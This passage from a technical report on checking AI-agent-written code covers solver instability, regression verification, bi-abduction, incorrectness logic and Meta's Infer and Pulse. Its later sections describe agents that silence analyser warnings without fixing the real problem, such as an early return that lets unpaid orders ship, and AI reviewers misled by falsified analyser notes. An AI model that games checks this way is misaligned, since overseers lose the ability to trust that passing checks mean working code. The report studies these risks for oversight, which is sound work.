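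At that average rate, a program with 1,000 queries has 26 that a renaming might break. Most edits would touch few of them, but a team that merges hundreds of agent-written changes a day would run into them constantly. The rate is likely higher during development, because Zhou and colleagues studied finished projects whose programmers had already fixed the worst cases. Raising the time limit to 150 seconds left most of the unstable queries unstable. Upgrading the solver made instability noticeably worse in three of the six projects. Between two Z3 releases, 285 queries went from stable to unstable, and two small changes to the way Z3 orders formulas accounted for about two-thirds of them.

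Solving time seems to vary most for difficult proofs. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran 60,000 shuffled query forms and found that queries with longer average solving times also varied more relative to that average. Their queries came from other kinds of program analysis and from a solver competition, so the result may not hold exactly for contracts.

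Instability also means that editing one function can break the proofs of others. *Accelerating Automated Program Verifiers by Automatic Proof Localization* (2025) points out that caching helps only while a proof obligation stays exactly the same, so even a small, irrelevant change to it means running the solver again. The cause of a failure can be far from the proof that fails. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues describe a lemma whose proof was unstable because of an unrelated function imported from a different package. Hiding that function's definition from the solver fixed the proof. Their tool found a stabilising change for 70% of 615 unstable queries from 12 projects, usually by dealing with a single formula. Someone still has to translate the repair into source code, but finding the formula by hand among thousands would be much harder.

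The problem is different in proof assistants such as Lean, where the proof is itself a text that can stop working after a function's body is edited, even if the function's behaviour stays the same. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 458 refactored versions of small Lean programs, had Lean certify that each behaved exactly like its original, and then re-ran the old proofs unchanged. All the proofs still worked when the refactoring wrapped the function's body in a local definition. When it moved all or part of the body into a helper function, only 4.3% of the benchmark's own proofs still worked on average, as did 13.3% to 26.8% of those written by three specialised AI provers. A typical proof begins by expanding the function's definition, which after this refactoring contains a call to the helper in place of the code that was moved.

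Those figures overstate how hard the proofs are to maintain. Mandiga and Li tried to repair some of the failed proofs by changing one identifier in each. This worked for 51 of 54 failures among the benchmark's proofs and 58 of 85 among the AI provers' proofs. The programs are very short, though, and proofs for a thousand-line module may be harder to repair.

### Comparing a change with the old version

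If the code has no contract, its old version can serve as one. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) describes the basic method, regression verification. A tool builds a small program that runs the old and new versions on the same input, and a verifier tries to prove that their outputs always agree. For code with side effects, the input and output must include the memory the function reads and writes.

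A successful proof guarantees that the edit preserved the behaviour being compared, but not that this behaviour was right. For example, after the edit that moved t := [b] in transfer, the two versions agree on transfers between different accounts but differ when an account transfers to itself. A check for full equivalence therefore rejects the new version, although it is better, because the check uses the old behaviour, including its bug, as the specification.

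Charalambous and colleagues set out weaker notions of equivalence for this reason. Full equivalence requires the same results on every input and termination on the same inputs. Partial equivalence compares only inputs on which the old version terminates. Conditional equivalence compares only inputs on which the old version satisfied a chosen property. For transfer, the property could be "the bank's total is the same afterwards". The old version violated it when it turned 100 into 130, so the new version may differ there and the edit passes.

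Their tool also limits the comparison to what callers can observe. In their example, a function that shrinks a box fails to reduce the height, and a patch corrects this. The function's one caller reads only the width, so a contract that specifies the width but not the height is enough to prove that the patch doesn't affect this caller. The tool uses the contract in place of the old function and compares it with the new function's code. On a benchmark of 272 pairs of C functions, it never wrongly certified a pair as equivalent among those it could decide, and it found nine pairs that the benchmark had wrongly labelled equivalent. However, like partial-correctness contracts, the method ignores runs that never finish, so a patch that made `transfer` loop forever could pass.

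When code has side effects, the result of the comparison depends on how much of memory it covers. The patch that adds a usage counter is equivalent to the old transfer if the comparison covers only the two balances, but not if it covers all of memory. Comparing only what the callers of transfer read would miss a monthly report that reads the counter without calling transfer. The safe default is therefore to compare everything and have someone approve each exception.

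This method suits refactoring and optimisation best, because both are meant to preserve behaviour. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to speed up Lean functions and prove the new versions equal to the old. The agents succeeded on 156 of 189 small functions, in one case replacing an exponential search with a table of stored results. They also produced 92 proved rewrites in 17 applications. Tests would have been a poor substitute for these proofs. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one optimisation harness had accepted.

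An AI framework first translated the applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. The proofs relate each new Lean function to the old one, but only testing checks that the translation matches the original program. The proofs cover state changes and exceptions expressed in Lean, because these count as part of a function's result. The study does not cover input and output or calls to foreign code, so it excludes the files and databases that many agent-written changes touch.

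A new feature is harder to check because the old version doesn't produce a correct result to compare with. Suppose the agent adds an optional fee to the transfer function. Regression verification can prove that the function behaves as before whenever the fee is zero, which shows that existing customers are unaffected. For any other fee, the two versions are supposed to differ, and someone has to specify by how much and which account receives the money.

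## How can a tool find contracts that nobody wrote?

Comparing a change with the old version needs no written contract, but it can only show that behaviour has stayed the same. A tool can also infer a contract from the code itself. For memory safety, which means no use of null or freed pointers and no leaked memory, it can often do this automatically using bi-abduction. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues introduced this technique in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-abduction* (2009), and a longer journal version from 2011 gives the full method. Their previous analyser could prove that programs made no pointer errors, but someone first had to study each program for days or weeks to write its preconditions.

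### What is missing and what is left over

The philosopher Charles Peirce used "abduction" to mean guessing a hypothesis that would explain something. In a program proof, the hypothesis is an extra assumption that would let a stuck proof continue.

Suppose an agent writes a function welcome(b), which opens a new account a containing 100 and then calls transfer(a, b, 30). Just before the call, the tool knows about the new account only, but transfer requires two accounts:

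```
known state A:     a ↦ 100
precondition G:    a ↦ X * b ↦ Y
```

X and Y stand for whatever the balances happen to be. A doesn't imply G, so an ordinary verifier would fail here. Bi-abduction looks for two further pieces of memory, M and F, that make the following true, where ⊢ means "implies":

```
A * M  ⊢  G * F
```

M is the missing part, which the call needs and the known state lacks. F is the frame, which the known state contains and the call doesn't need. In this case M is b ↦ Y, and F is emp, the empty heap. If welcome also opens a savings account c containing 200 before the call, M stays the same and F becomes c ↦ 200:

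```
a ↦ 100 * c ↦ 200  *  b ↦ Y   ⊢   a ↦ X * b ↦ Y  *  c ↦ 200
                      (M)                           (F)
```

The tool adds M to the precondition of welcome, because account b must have existed before welcome ran. The frame rule lets it carry F past the call unchanged, so its description of the state after the call still includes the fact that c holds 200.

Other answers also satisfy the formula. For example, M could include an unrelated cell as long as F included it too. The tool looks for a small M because more callers can meet a precondition that requires fewer cells. To find one, it cancels cells that appear at the same address on both sides. Here it cancels a, which also fixes X as 100. It puts any unmatched cell that G requires into M, then subtracts G from A * M to get F.

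### From an empty precondition to a summary

To infer a contract for transfer itself, the tool runs the body symbolically, which means on formulas instead of actual balances. It starts with an empty precondition and adds each missing part as it finds it:

| Statement | Missing part M | Precondition so far | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | emp | emp |
| s := [a] | a ↦ X | a ↦ X | a ↦ X |
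| t := [b] | b ↦ Y | a ↦ X * b ↦ Y | a ↦ X * b ↦ Y |
| [a] := s − n | emp | a ↦ X * b ↦ Y | a ↦ X − n * b ↦ Y |
| [b] := t + n | emp | a ↦ X * b ↦ Y | a ↦ X − n * b ↦ Y + n |

The tool doesn't have to start again when it reaches the second statement and finds that it needs account b. The first statement ran without b's cell, so by the frame rule it would have left that cell unchanged if the cell had been there.

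The final precondition and state together form the function's summary, an inferred contract that the tool stores and uses wherever another function calls transfer. How much a summary records depends on the tool. Abductor, the prototype that Calcagno and colleagues built, handled little arithmetic, so it would probably have recorded only that both cells still exist afterwards.

Sometimes the tool can't move a missing fact back to the start of a function. Suppose a function gets a number from f and passes it to g, which requires a nonzero number. If f's contract allows any result, no condition at the start of the function can guarantee that g will receive a nonzero number, so the tool finds no contract for the function.

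The summary of transfer also contains an assumption about aliasing. When the tool reached t := [b], it already had a's cell, so it could have assumed that b was the same account and added no new cell. Abductor doesn't try this possibility unless the code tests whether the two are equal, because trying every possible alias would multiply the cases. The inferred precondition therefore requires two different accounts, although the code would also run on one without a memory error. For a direct call to transfer(a, a, 30), the tool would have to add a second cell at address a, which is impossible, so it finds no contract for the caller. But a caller that passes on two of its own parameters gets a precondition that they differ, and so does that caller's caller. These preconditions exclude the case in which the bug creates money, but people might never check that they hold.

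Loops need an extra step. Suppose the agent writes a function that frees an account's transaction history, a linked list starting at x, one entry at a time. On the first pass through the loop, the tool infers that x must be an entry. On the second pass it infers that there must be another entry after it, and the precondition keeps growing:

```
x ↦ X₁
x ↦ X₁ * X₁ ↦ X₂
x ↦ X₁ * X₁ ↦ X₂ * X₂ ↦ X₃
...
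```

To stop this, the tool replaces the two-entry chain with ls(x, X₂), which means a list segment of unknown length from x to X₂. Adding another entry then gives ls(x, X₃), which differs only in a variable name, so the tool can stop searching. The loop ends when the pointer is null, and the precondition becomes ls(x, null), a complete list.

Going from two entries to any number is a guess. Calcagno and colleagues defend it by arguing that programs rarely work on lists of two or three entries and then fail on four or five. But a loop that moves forward two entries at a time crashes on lists of odd length, and the tool would still guess that any list is safe. So Abductor then runs a standard analysis that tries to prove the function safe from each guessed precondition, without adding to it, and discards the guess if the proof fails. Abductor found safe preconditions for 12 of 13 small list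 programs. For the other, which merges two sorted lists, it discarded all 30 of its guesses.

### Analysing a change by itself

The tool starts with functions that call no others, then moves up to their callers, using the stored summaries at each call. Calcagno and colleagues call such an analysis compositional, because it computes the result for a program from the results for its parts. To analyse welcome, the tool needs the summary of transfer but not its body, and to analyse transfer it needs nothing from the callers. It can therefore handle a library with no main program, or an unfinished program. If it can't analyse one function, it can still get results for others.

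After an edit, the tool reanalyses the changed function and reuses its earlier results for every function that doesn't depend on the changed one. This resembles the modular verification of the 1,000-function bank, except that the tool computes a new summary from each new body, while a written contract changes only when someone edits it. If the summary changes, the tool has to reanalyse the function's callers.

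Calcagno and colleagues ran Abductor on three million lines of the Linux kernel, with a limit of one second per function. The run took about two hours and 40 minutes on one processor core. It produced at least one usable contract for 86,268 of 143,768 functions, or 60%. Earlier analyses that examined linked data this closely had handled only about 10,000 lines, and only for a restricted family of programs. Most of the Linux contracts were simple, since few functions walk through a whole data structure.

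These results relied on large assumptions. Abductor ignored concurrency and assumed that library functions had no side effects when it didn't have their code. Calcagno and colleagues say the second assumption is often harmless for proving pointer safety. But it would be a poor assumption for checking what a change leaves alone, because the unseen function may write to the log or the database.

### Why an inferred contract can be true of bad code

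Suppose the agent gets a sign wrong and writes a transfer function that adds n to both accounts. A tool that understands the arithmetic would infer this:

```
{a ↦ X * b ↦ Y}  transfer(a, b, n)  {a ↦ X + n * b ↦ Y + n}
```

The tool reports nothing, because the contract is true and the function makes no memory errors. An inferred contract describes what the code does, so only someone who knows what the bank wants can tell that the code should do something else.

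Unwanted side effects can get through in the same way. When the agent added a usage counter to transfer, the patch failed against the written contract because the precondition didn't include the counter. A tool that infers the contract adds the missing cell, count ↦ K, to the precondition, and the patch passes. The new summary does include the counter, so a tool that compared the summaries from before and after a change could show a reviewer that the function now touches more memory. That check looks easy to run on code without written contracts, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether the extra write was wanted.

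### Proving that a bug is real

Meta's analyser Infer brought bi-abduction into everyday use. The method was designed to prove that code has no bugs, but developers wanted Infer to find them. A proof can fail because the code is wrong or because the analysis has lost some detail. Abductor flagged 84 possible memory leaks in the mail server Cyrus imapd. Calcagno and colleagues judged 19 clearly real and 26 false, and couldn't easily decide about the other 39. Infer's failed proofs were ambiguous in the same way, so it chose which ones to report using heuristics that its developers refined with feedback from programmers. Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) note in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* that these heuristics had no clear formal basis.

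The difficulty arises because a Hoare triple's postcondition must cover every state in which the code can finish, but may also include states that never occur, which is called over-approximation. For example, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 0} is true, even though x can't be 0 at the end. Similarly, a postcondition that allows a null pointer doesn't prove that the pointer is ever null.

Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic reverses the requirement. A triple in this logic has square brackets, and [P] C [Q] means that C can reach every state in Q from some state in P. Q may leave out states that occur, but it can't include any that don't. This is under-approximation, and it gives different answers for the same line of code:

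```
[x ≥ 0]  x := x + 1  [x = 5]     true:  starting from 4 leads to 5
[x ≥ 0]  x := x + 1  [x ≥ 0]     false: nothing allowed leads to 0
```

*Outcome Logic* (2023) shows how this helps with a common C bug. The function malloc returns a new memory cell, or null if it can't get one, and the program writes to the result without checking:

```
[true]  x := malloc(); [x] := 1  [er: x = null]
```

The label er marks a run that ends in an error. This triple proves that the program can crash, without covering the runs that succeed. An analyser that uses this logic can skip some branches and stop each loop after a few iterations. It may then miss bugs, but the bugs it finds are still real.

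The frame rule breaks if one simply combines this logic with standard separation logic. After free(x), which gives x's cell back to the system, standard separation logic describes the remaining heap as empty. The frame rule would then allow someone to add x ↦ − to both sides:

```
[x ↦ − * x ↦ −]  free(x)  [x ↦ −]
```

No heap satisfies the precondition, because it requires two cells at one address. Many heaps satisfy the postcondition, so the triple is false, because free(x) can't reach those heaps from a state that can't exist. In Hoare's logic, a triple with an impossible precondition is true, because it only covers runs that start in a state satisfying the precondition.

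*Local Reasoning About the Presence of Bugs* (Raad, Berdine and colleagues, 2020) repaired the rule by keeping a record of the freed cell. The assertion x ↦̸ means that the program has freed the cell at x, and it occupies part of the heap, as x ↦ − does. The two can't both be true of separate parts of one heap, so adding x ↦ − now makes both sides of the triple impossible, and the triple is trivially true. The resulting logic is called incorrectness separation logic.

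The same record lets an analyser catch code that uses freed memory. Raad and colleagues give an example modelled on bugs at Facebook, in which a C++ function keeps a pointer to an item in a growable array and then adds another item. If the array is full, the library moves it to a new block of memory and frees the old one, so the function's next read through the pointer uses freed memory. The proof describes only the array and its old and new blocks, whatever else the program has in memory.

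### When Pulse reports a bug

Infer's Pulse engine uses this approach, and Infer's manual now lists the original bi-abduction checker as deprecated and replaced by Pulse. Le and colleagues built a research version, Pulse-X, that keeps bi-abduction but uses it to infer under-approximate summaries, including summaries of runs that end in an error.

A tool that can prove an error is possible must still decide whether to report it. For example, a function that takes a pointer x and writes 10 to the cell it points to will crash if x is null, and the logic can prove this. But many functions are like that, and most callers never pass null, so warning about all of them would make the useful reports hard to find.

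Le and colleagues therefore distinguish manifest errors, which can happen whatever state the function is called in, from latent errors, such as the crash on null, which depend on the caller. Pulse-X stores latent errors in the function's summary without reporting them. If it later analyses a caller that passes null whatever its own inputs are, the error becomes manifest in that caller, and Pulse-X reports it there. Pulse-X does report memory leaks even when they are latent, because the fault is rarely in the caller.

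A theorem shows that if a function in a complete program has a manifest error, then either the program never calls that function or some run from the start of the program reaches an error. In a version of the encryption library OpenSSL, Pulse-X found 306 potential issues and reported only 26. Developers have since fixed 19 of those and left three, and the functions containing the other four no longer exist. In a newer version, Pulse-X reported that a function could write through a null pointer. An OpenSSL maintainer at first called the report a false alarm, because the program's memory-allocation function stops safely when it gets null. But Pulse-X lists the calls that lead to each error, and this list showed that the code called a different function with the same name, which lacked the safeguard.

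Latent errors matter for code that an agent adds to an existing program. *Whose fault is it anyway?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant writes a C function that copies image data through a pointer. The existing code sets the pointer to null after the first call and then calls the function again. Pulse reports nothing when it analyzes the function alone. It finds the crash only when it also analyzes the callers, and it reports the crash at a loop several calls further up.

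The theorem applies to an idealised model, and real programs call functions whose code isn't available to Pulse. After such a call, Pulse discards its information about any data the function could reach through its arguments. Infer's *Pulse* documentation shows that this can cause both missed bugs and false alarms. In one example, a program allocates memory, passes it to an unknown function and never frees it. Pulse doesn't report the leak, because the unknown function might have freed the memory. In another, the unknown function always sets a value to 5, and the code after it writes through a null pointer only if the value isn't 5. That write can never happen, but Pulse reports an error because it has no information about what the function does to the value.

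### Two meanings of no report

An analyser that finished its work and reported nothing may have proved something or merely failed to find anything:

| | Proof by over-approximation, as in Abductor | Bug search by under-approximation, as in Pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Runs covered | All runs that start from the inferred precondition | The runs that the tool explored |
| No report | No memory errors in those runs, if the assumptions hold | The tool found no error it was willing to report, and there may still be one |
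| A report | The proof failed, perhaps because of a bug | A real run reaches the error, if the assumptions hold |

When Abductor reports nothing about a function, that counts as a proof only if it found a contract for the function, and in the Linux run it found none for 40% of functions. When Infer's original engine reported nothing, the result was harder to interpret, because either the proof had succeeded or the heuristics had hidden a failure.

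A team that wants both proofs and reliable bug reports can't simply combine the two kinds of summary, because a summary for proving safety has to include every possible outcome, while Pulse's summaries may leave some out. *Outcome Logic* (2024) presents a logic that covers both kinds of reasoning and would let the two analyses share summaries in many cases. A tool built on this logic could drop outcomes when looking for bugs and keep them all when attempting a proof.

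An analyser can also report nothing because it never ran. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that can run Infer on pull requests, skips Infer's analysis of C and C++ when the project has no compilation database, a file that lists how to compile each source file. It also skips Java unless someone has turned Java analysis on.

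## What have companies achieved with separation-logic analysers?

Infer has probably affected more working programmers than any other separation-logic analyser. The startup Monoidics developed it, and Facebook (now Meta) bought Monoidics in 2013. By 2015, Infer was checking every change to Facebook's main mobile apps, which more than a billion people used. Mobile apps were a sensible place to start because a fix reaches users only when they install the update, whereas engineers can fix a website on the company's servers the same day.

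### From a code change to a comment

*Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2015) describes how Facebook uses Infer to check code changes. Every night, Infer analyses all the code of the Android and iOS apps, which can take over four hours, and stores the summaries it infers. Programmers submit each change for review by colleagues before it joins the main codebase. Infer analyses the change at that point, reusing the stored summaries of all functions that don't depend on the changed code. If it finds a possible bug, it comments on the relevant line in the review tool, alongside the comments from colleagues.

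In 2015, Infer's comments had to arrive within ten minutes on average. By 2019 the target was 15 to 20 minutes, including the time to fetch and build the code, and Infer was handling tens of millions of lines. That is fast enough for code review, so the deployment shows that frame-based reasoning can keep pace with thousands of changes a day to a very large codebase, at least for simple properties that a tool can infer by itself.

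Facebook published a timing test in 2017 that shows how much time Infer saves by reusing stored results. The test used OpenSSL, which had over 300,000 lines of code in 700 files. On one processor core, Infer took five minutes to translate the code into its internal form and 22 minutes to analyse it. The engineers then fixed one bug by adding a null check and ran Infer again, and both steps together took 41 seconds. The test is close to a best case, because the edit was in one of OpenSSL's command-line programs, which other code rarely calls. An edit to a function with hundreds of callers could require much more work.

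By default, Infer comments only on problems that a change introduces. It analyses the code before and after the change and compares the two lists of problems. It matches problems by bug type and the parts of the error message that don't depend on location, so moving a function to another file doesn't cause its old warnings to be reported as new. Programmers like this because they aren't held responsible for other people's code. But a change that gets no comments may still rely on code with known warnings.

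The same 2017 post describes a bug in DuckDuckGo's Android app. A function looks up a news feed in a database and gets null if no row matches. It passes the result to a second function, which crashes if it tries to read the feed's address from null. Infer's summary of the lookup lists both possible results, a valid feed or null, and its summary of the second function requires a valid feed. Infer checks both results against that requirement and finds that null doesn't meet it. A tool that examines one function at a time would miss this bug unless someone had added notes to the code about which values can be null.

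Many of the bugs that Facebook's programmers fix involve more than one function. The company looked at 100 recent fixes in several categories and found that most of the null dereferences in Java were of this kind. In Objective-C, more of them involved a single function, partly because Facebook had given Infer many simple checks for that language. The sample contains only bugs that Infer found and someone fixed, so it can't show how common multi-function bugs are overall.

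### Ignored at night, fixed in review

Infer's first deployment at Facebook failed. It ran nightly on the whole Android codebase, and the Infer team went through the resulting list of problems and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. The fix rate, the proportion of reported issues that programmers resolve, was close to 0%. The team had worked hard on accuracy and believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

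The team then switched to commenting on changes during review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and the share of false alarms stayed the same.

Programmers gave two reasons. First, a report about old code interrupts their current work, and they have to remember or work out how that code behaves, whereas during review they are already thinking about the code. Second, a report from a nightly list may go to the wrong person, since whoever wrote the bug may have changed teams or left the company, while a comment on a change almost always goes to someone who knows the code.

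When Facebook released Infer's source code in 2015, the company reported that its programmers were fixing hundreds of potential bugs a month, with a fix rate of around 80% in recent months. Between 2014 and 2019, they resolved more than 100,000 issues. According to the programme of PLDI's workshop on the tool, *infer 2023* (2023), Infer analysed thousands of changes a month at Meta, leading to thousands of fixes before the bugs reached the codebase.

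### What a fix rate measures

Academic studies of analysers usually report the false-positive rate, the share of reports that describe errors that can't happen. Facebook's 2017 post calls this rate "for all practical purposes, unmeasurable" in a large codebase that keeps changing. One of the OpenSSL reports shows why. It warned that a pointer could be null and gave a 61-step explanation that ran through eight functions in six files. After several hours, the Infer team still couldn't tell whether those steps could happen in a real run. An OpenSSL developer fixed the code anyway, so the report counts as a success by fix rate, though nobody established that the bug was real.

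The fix rate is a reasonable measure for a company deciding whether a tool is worth its programmers' time. Programmers could ignore a comment they disagreed with, so a rate of 70% means that people who knew the code usually thought the fix worth making. But the rate also depends heavily on how the reports reach people. It rose from almost nothing to 70% when the reports moved from a nightly list to review comments. Facebook later built Getafix, a tool that learns from programmers' past edits and suggests a fix next to a report. These suggestions raised the fix rate from 56% to 62% for one kind of null warning and from 51% to 59% for another, although Infer's warnings were no more accurate than before.

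Many bugs can also remain when the fix rate is high. Suppose a month's changes contain 100 memory errors. One analyser reports ten of them and programmers fix eight, which gives a fix rate of 80% and leaves 92 errors in the code. Another reports 90 and programmers fix 60, which leaves only 40 errors. Its fix rate is 67%, so a company that compared the two by fix rate would choose the one that leaves more errors.

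Facebook's analysis team searched records of crashes on users' phones for bugs that its tools should have caught. The team chose deeper analysis over simple pattern checks because it cared about missed bugs. But it made no claim about the proportion missed, since nobody knows how many undiscovered bugs a codebase contains. The published record therefore shows that programmers found Infer's reports worth acting on, but not how safe the remaining code was.

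### What Infer looks for

In 2015, Infer reported null dereferences, memory leaks and resource leaks, such as a file that the program opens and never closes. It has since added checks for use after free and data races, among others. *Current State of the Industrial-Strength Infer Static Analysis Platform*, a keynote at VMCAI in January 2026, still gave null dereferences, resource leaks and memory safety as the main examples. According to Meta's *About Infer*, the tool verifies "select properties" of every code change for a large range of projects, including Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp.

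Those properties leave out much of what a reviewer needs to know. Calcagno and colleagues stated in 2015 that the inferred specifications cover memory safety and not functional correctness, so Infer would not flag the transfer function that adds money to both accounts. If the agent was asked to add a fee and forgot, there is no faulty line to flag. Infer also misses most misuse of authority, because a script that deletes the customer table using a valid password may have no memory errors. It can track data from an untrusted source to a sensitive operation, which helps with some security problems, but someone has to decide in advance which sources and operations matter.

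The release notes for *Infer version v1.3.0*, from May 2026, show that Facebook is still actively developing the tool. This version removes the original bi-abduction checker, which was already deprecated. Infer can also analyse Python, mainly to find asynchronous calls whose results the program never waits for, and Swift, mainly to find objects that keep each other in memory. Support for Rust is experimental. A new check finds functions that call themselves forever with the same arguments, and another, off by default, looks for infinite loops, which partial-correctness proofs do not rule out.

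The release also deprecates two checkers called Purity and Impurity, which identify functions without and with side effects. Of Infer's checkers, they came closest to reporting directly what a function writes to. Their likely removal will make it slightly harder to find out what an agent's change doesn't modify, although Pulse's summaries still contain much of that information. A new tool, Semdiff, compares two versions of Python or Hack code and filters out edits that don't change the code's meaning. That could save reviewers some reading, but Semdiff doesn't prove anything about side effects.

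Meta does not appear to have published anything on how well Infer works on AI-written code, or on whether the company's coding agents receive Infer's reports. Meta's published fix rates all seem to date from 2019 or earlier, when people wrote nearly all the code, so a rate of 70% or 80% may not hold for code written by agents.

Other companies have published less. *InferFix* (2023), a study of using language models to repair the bugs that Infer finds, lists Amazon and Microsoft among Infer's industrial users. Microsoft also built InferSharp, which translates C# and related languages into a form that Infer can analyse. Mozilla and Spotify have also used Infer. None of these companies seems to have published fix rates comparable to Facebook's.

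Amazon's own analyser also works function by function and combines the results. TPSA's *Building the Cloud with Continuous Assurances using Static Analysis* (2026), an abstract for a workshop talk, describes how Amazon first used the analyser to look for vulnerabilities during code review. Amazon later used it to verify that cloud storage services encrypt the data they store, and then to map how data moves between services so that it could enforce policies. The analyser tracks the flow of data and may not use separation logic. But it suggests that compositional analysis can check whether programs follow a company's rules about data, as well as whether they crash, once the company has written those rules down.

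### How many bugs analysers miss

Researchers measure how many bugs an analyser misses by checking whether it reports bugs already found by other means. Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, ran three widely used analysers, including Infer, on 15 Java projects with 594 known bugs. An analyser can flag the right line for the wrong reason, so they checked each apparent success by hand. Together, the three tools caught about 27 of the bugs and missed 95.5%, a figure that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) cite as evidence of how little such tools find.

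That result mostly reflects Infer's scope. The study's bugs come from Defects4J, a collection of faults that made at least one of a project's own tests fail. Many of them are wrong results of a kind Infer was never designed to detect, so the study does not show that Infer misses 95% of null dereferences. Scope still matters for oversight, because a reviewer who sees no comments from Infer on a Java change has learned very little about whether the code gives the right answers.

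*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) is closer to Infer's strengths. It tested six analysers on 27 open-source C programs containing 192 real security vulnerabilities, more than half of them memory-related. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities, and even by the most lenient count, none found more than about 53%. Combining several tools reduced the share missed to between 30% and 69%, but raised the share of functions flagged by about 15 percentage points, and someone would have to inspect each flagged function.

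Lipp and colleagues could only get an April 2018 version of Infer to run on the old system that some of the programs needed. That version predates Pulse, so the study doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities Infer would find today. The study's more lasting lesson is that deliberately planted bugs, which often change a single instruction, are much easier to find than the vulnerabilities in real programs. Earlier researchers had tested Infer on Juliet, a suite of small C and C++ programs with planted bugs, and it found 79% of them on average.

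The study by Lin and colleagues that included the image-copying example provides some evidence about Pulse. They took 53 functions from five open-source C projects, none with a known safety problem, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each rewrite every function five times. Of the 429 versions that compiled, 159 (37%) had a memory bug when put back in the project. Lin and colleagues confirmed the bugs with Pulse and by comparing each new function with the original by hand. Their figures for the individual projects imply that Pulse missed about 21 of the 159 (13%).

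The 37% is out of date because today's models write much better code than those two did in 2024. The 13% may be less outdated, as it depends more on Pulse than on the model. But it is a share of the known bugs only, and there may be others that neither Pulse nor the manual check caught.

The newest figures come from analysers that search for suspicious patterns and don't use separation logic. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran two of them, Semgrep and Bandit, on Python programs written by three AI models. On one benchmark, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs, since many of the weaknesses have no recognisable pattern. Another benchmark tests web applications by attacking them while they run. Among the strongest model's working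 applications, 39% of those flagged were open to attack, compared with 41% overall, so a flag did not help distinguish unsafe applications from safe ones.

### When an agent answers the report

An agent removes some of the obstacles Infer met at Facebook. Interruptions don't disrupt its work, and it can read unfamiliar code in seconds, so it might work well from the nightly list that programmers ignored. Speed would matter more than before. An agent that revised a change five times and waited 15 minutes for each analysis would spend 75 minutes waiting, while five runs as fast as the second one on OpenSSL would take under four minutes.

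The fix rate, however, is a much weaker measure of whether reports are useful when an agent makes the fixes. Facebook's 70% fix rate reflected thousands of decisions by people who could have left the code unchanged. If a company tells an agent to keep working until the analyser reports nothing, the fix rate will approach 100% whether the reports are useful or not. The company then needs another measure of whether the code is getting better, preferably one that the agent isn't working towards. The crash records that Facebook already collected would be a good start.

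An agent can also remove a report without solving the underlying problem. Getafix shows how easily this could happen, although it predates coding agents. In one experiment, Facebook used it on about 2,000 null warnings in part of Instagram's code. It produced patches for about 60% of them, and 1,077 of those patches (about 90%) passed an automatic check that the code compiled and Infer's warning disappeared. One pattern Getafix learned makes a function return early if an object is null.

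This is often the right fix, but it could be a bad one in the bank example. Suppose that transfer crashes when it can't find the customer's account, and an agent adds a line that returns early in that case. Infer's warning goes away, but the function that called transfer now carries on as if the customer had paid and ships the order. The crash would have prevented that. Infer can't report the problem because it has no contract stating that the money must move. At Facebook, an engineer had to approve each of Getafix's suggestions and might have noticed the mistake, but an agent working alone has no such check.

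Lunghi and colleagues measured how well a clean analyser report indicates secure code. In one of their methods, an analyser runs after every line that an AI model writes. If the analyser raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the model's instructions, and has the model continue from there. They tested this and other methods on 73 Python tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions, which should favour the analysers. To judge security independently, they used another AI model, which agreed with each of two human experts more often than the experts agreed with each other.

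With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose from 10% to 57%. The share that worked and that the judge considered secure rose much less, from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own code, with no analyser, achieved 63.5%, though it used about ten times as much output. The share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons across the three models and the methods that used an analyser, but the judge confirmed a significant gain in only two. Measuring success by the analyser's own reports would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

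The models also followed alerts that they should have ignored. Each task in the benchmark of web applications requires the server to accept connections from any network address, because otherwise the tests can't reach it. Semgrep has a rule against this setting. The instructions told the models to follow an alert only if it didn't conflict with the task, but the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that an attack could break fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that worked at all also fell, from 66% to 48%. Part of the drop in successful attacks may therefore come from applications that nobody could reach.

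These experiments used pattern-based tools on short Python programs, and Infer might do better. Pulse's call traces would give an agent more information, and its under-approximate reasoning should produce fewer false alarms for the agent to act on. Meta could test fairly easily whether this leads to better fixes, using the data it has.

The reviewer may be an AI model too, and false analyser output can mislead it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) built an analyser that produces notes about C and C++ functions, such as whether a check protects a risky operation. They gave models from four vendors these notes, sometimes falsified, with real vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. False notes that a missing check was present reduced the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that an existing check was missing never reduced accuracy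 significantly, because the models often looked for the check and found it.

This asymmetry is a problem for oversight because a false assurance lets a bad change through, while a false alarm mostly wastes time. Infer usually gives no such assurances. It reports nothing when it finds no problem, and Liu and Gao didn't test how an empty report affects models. But a review system that turned an empty list of reports into a note such as "memory safety checked" would give the model the kind of evidence it is least likely to reject. Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the reviewing model which notes had failed, worked better. With false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs of functions. A second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

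## What if several threads, or the outside world, share the state?

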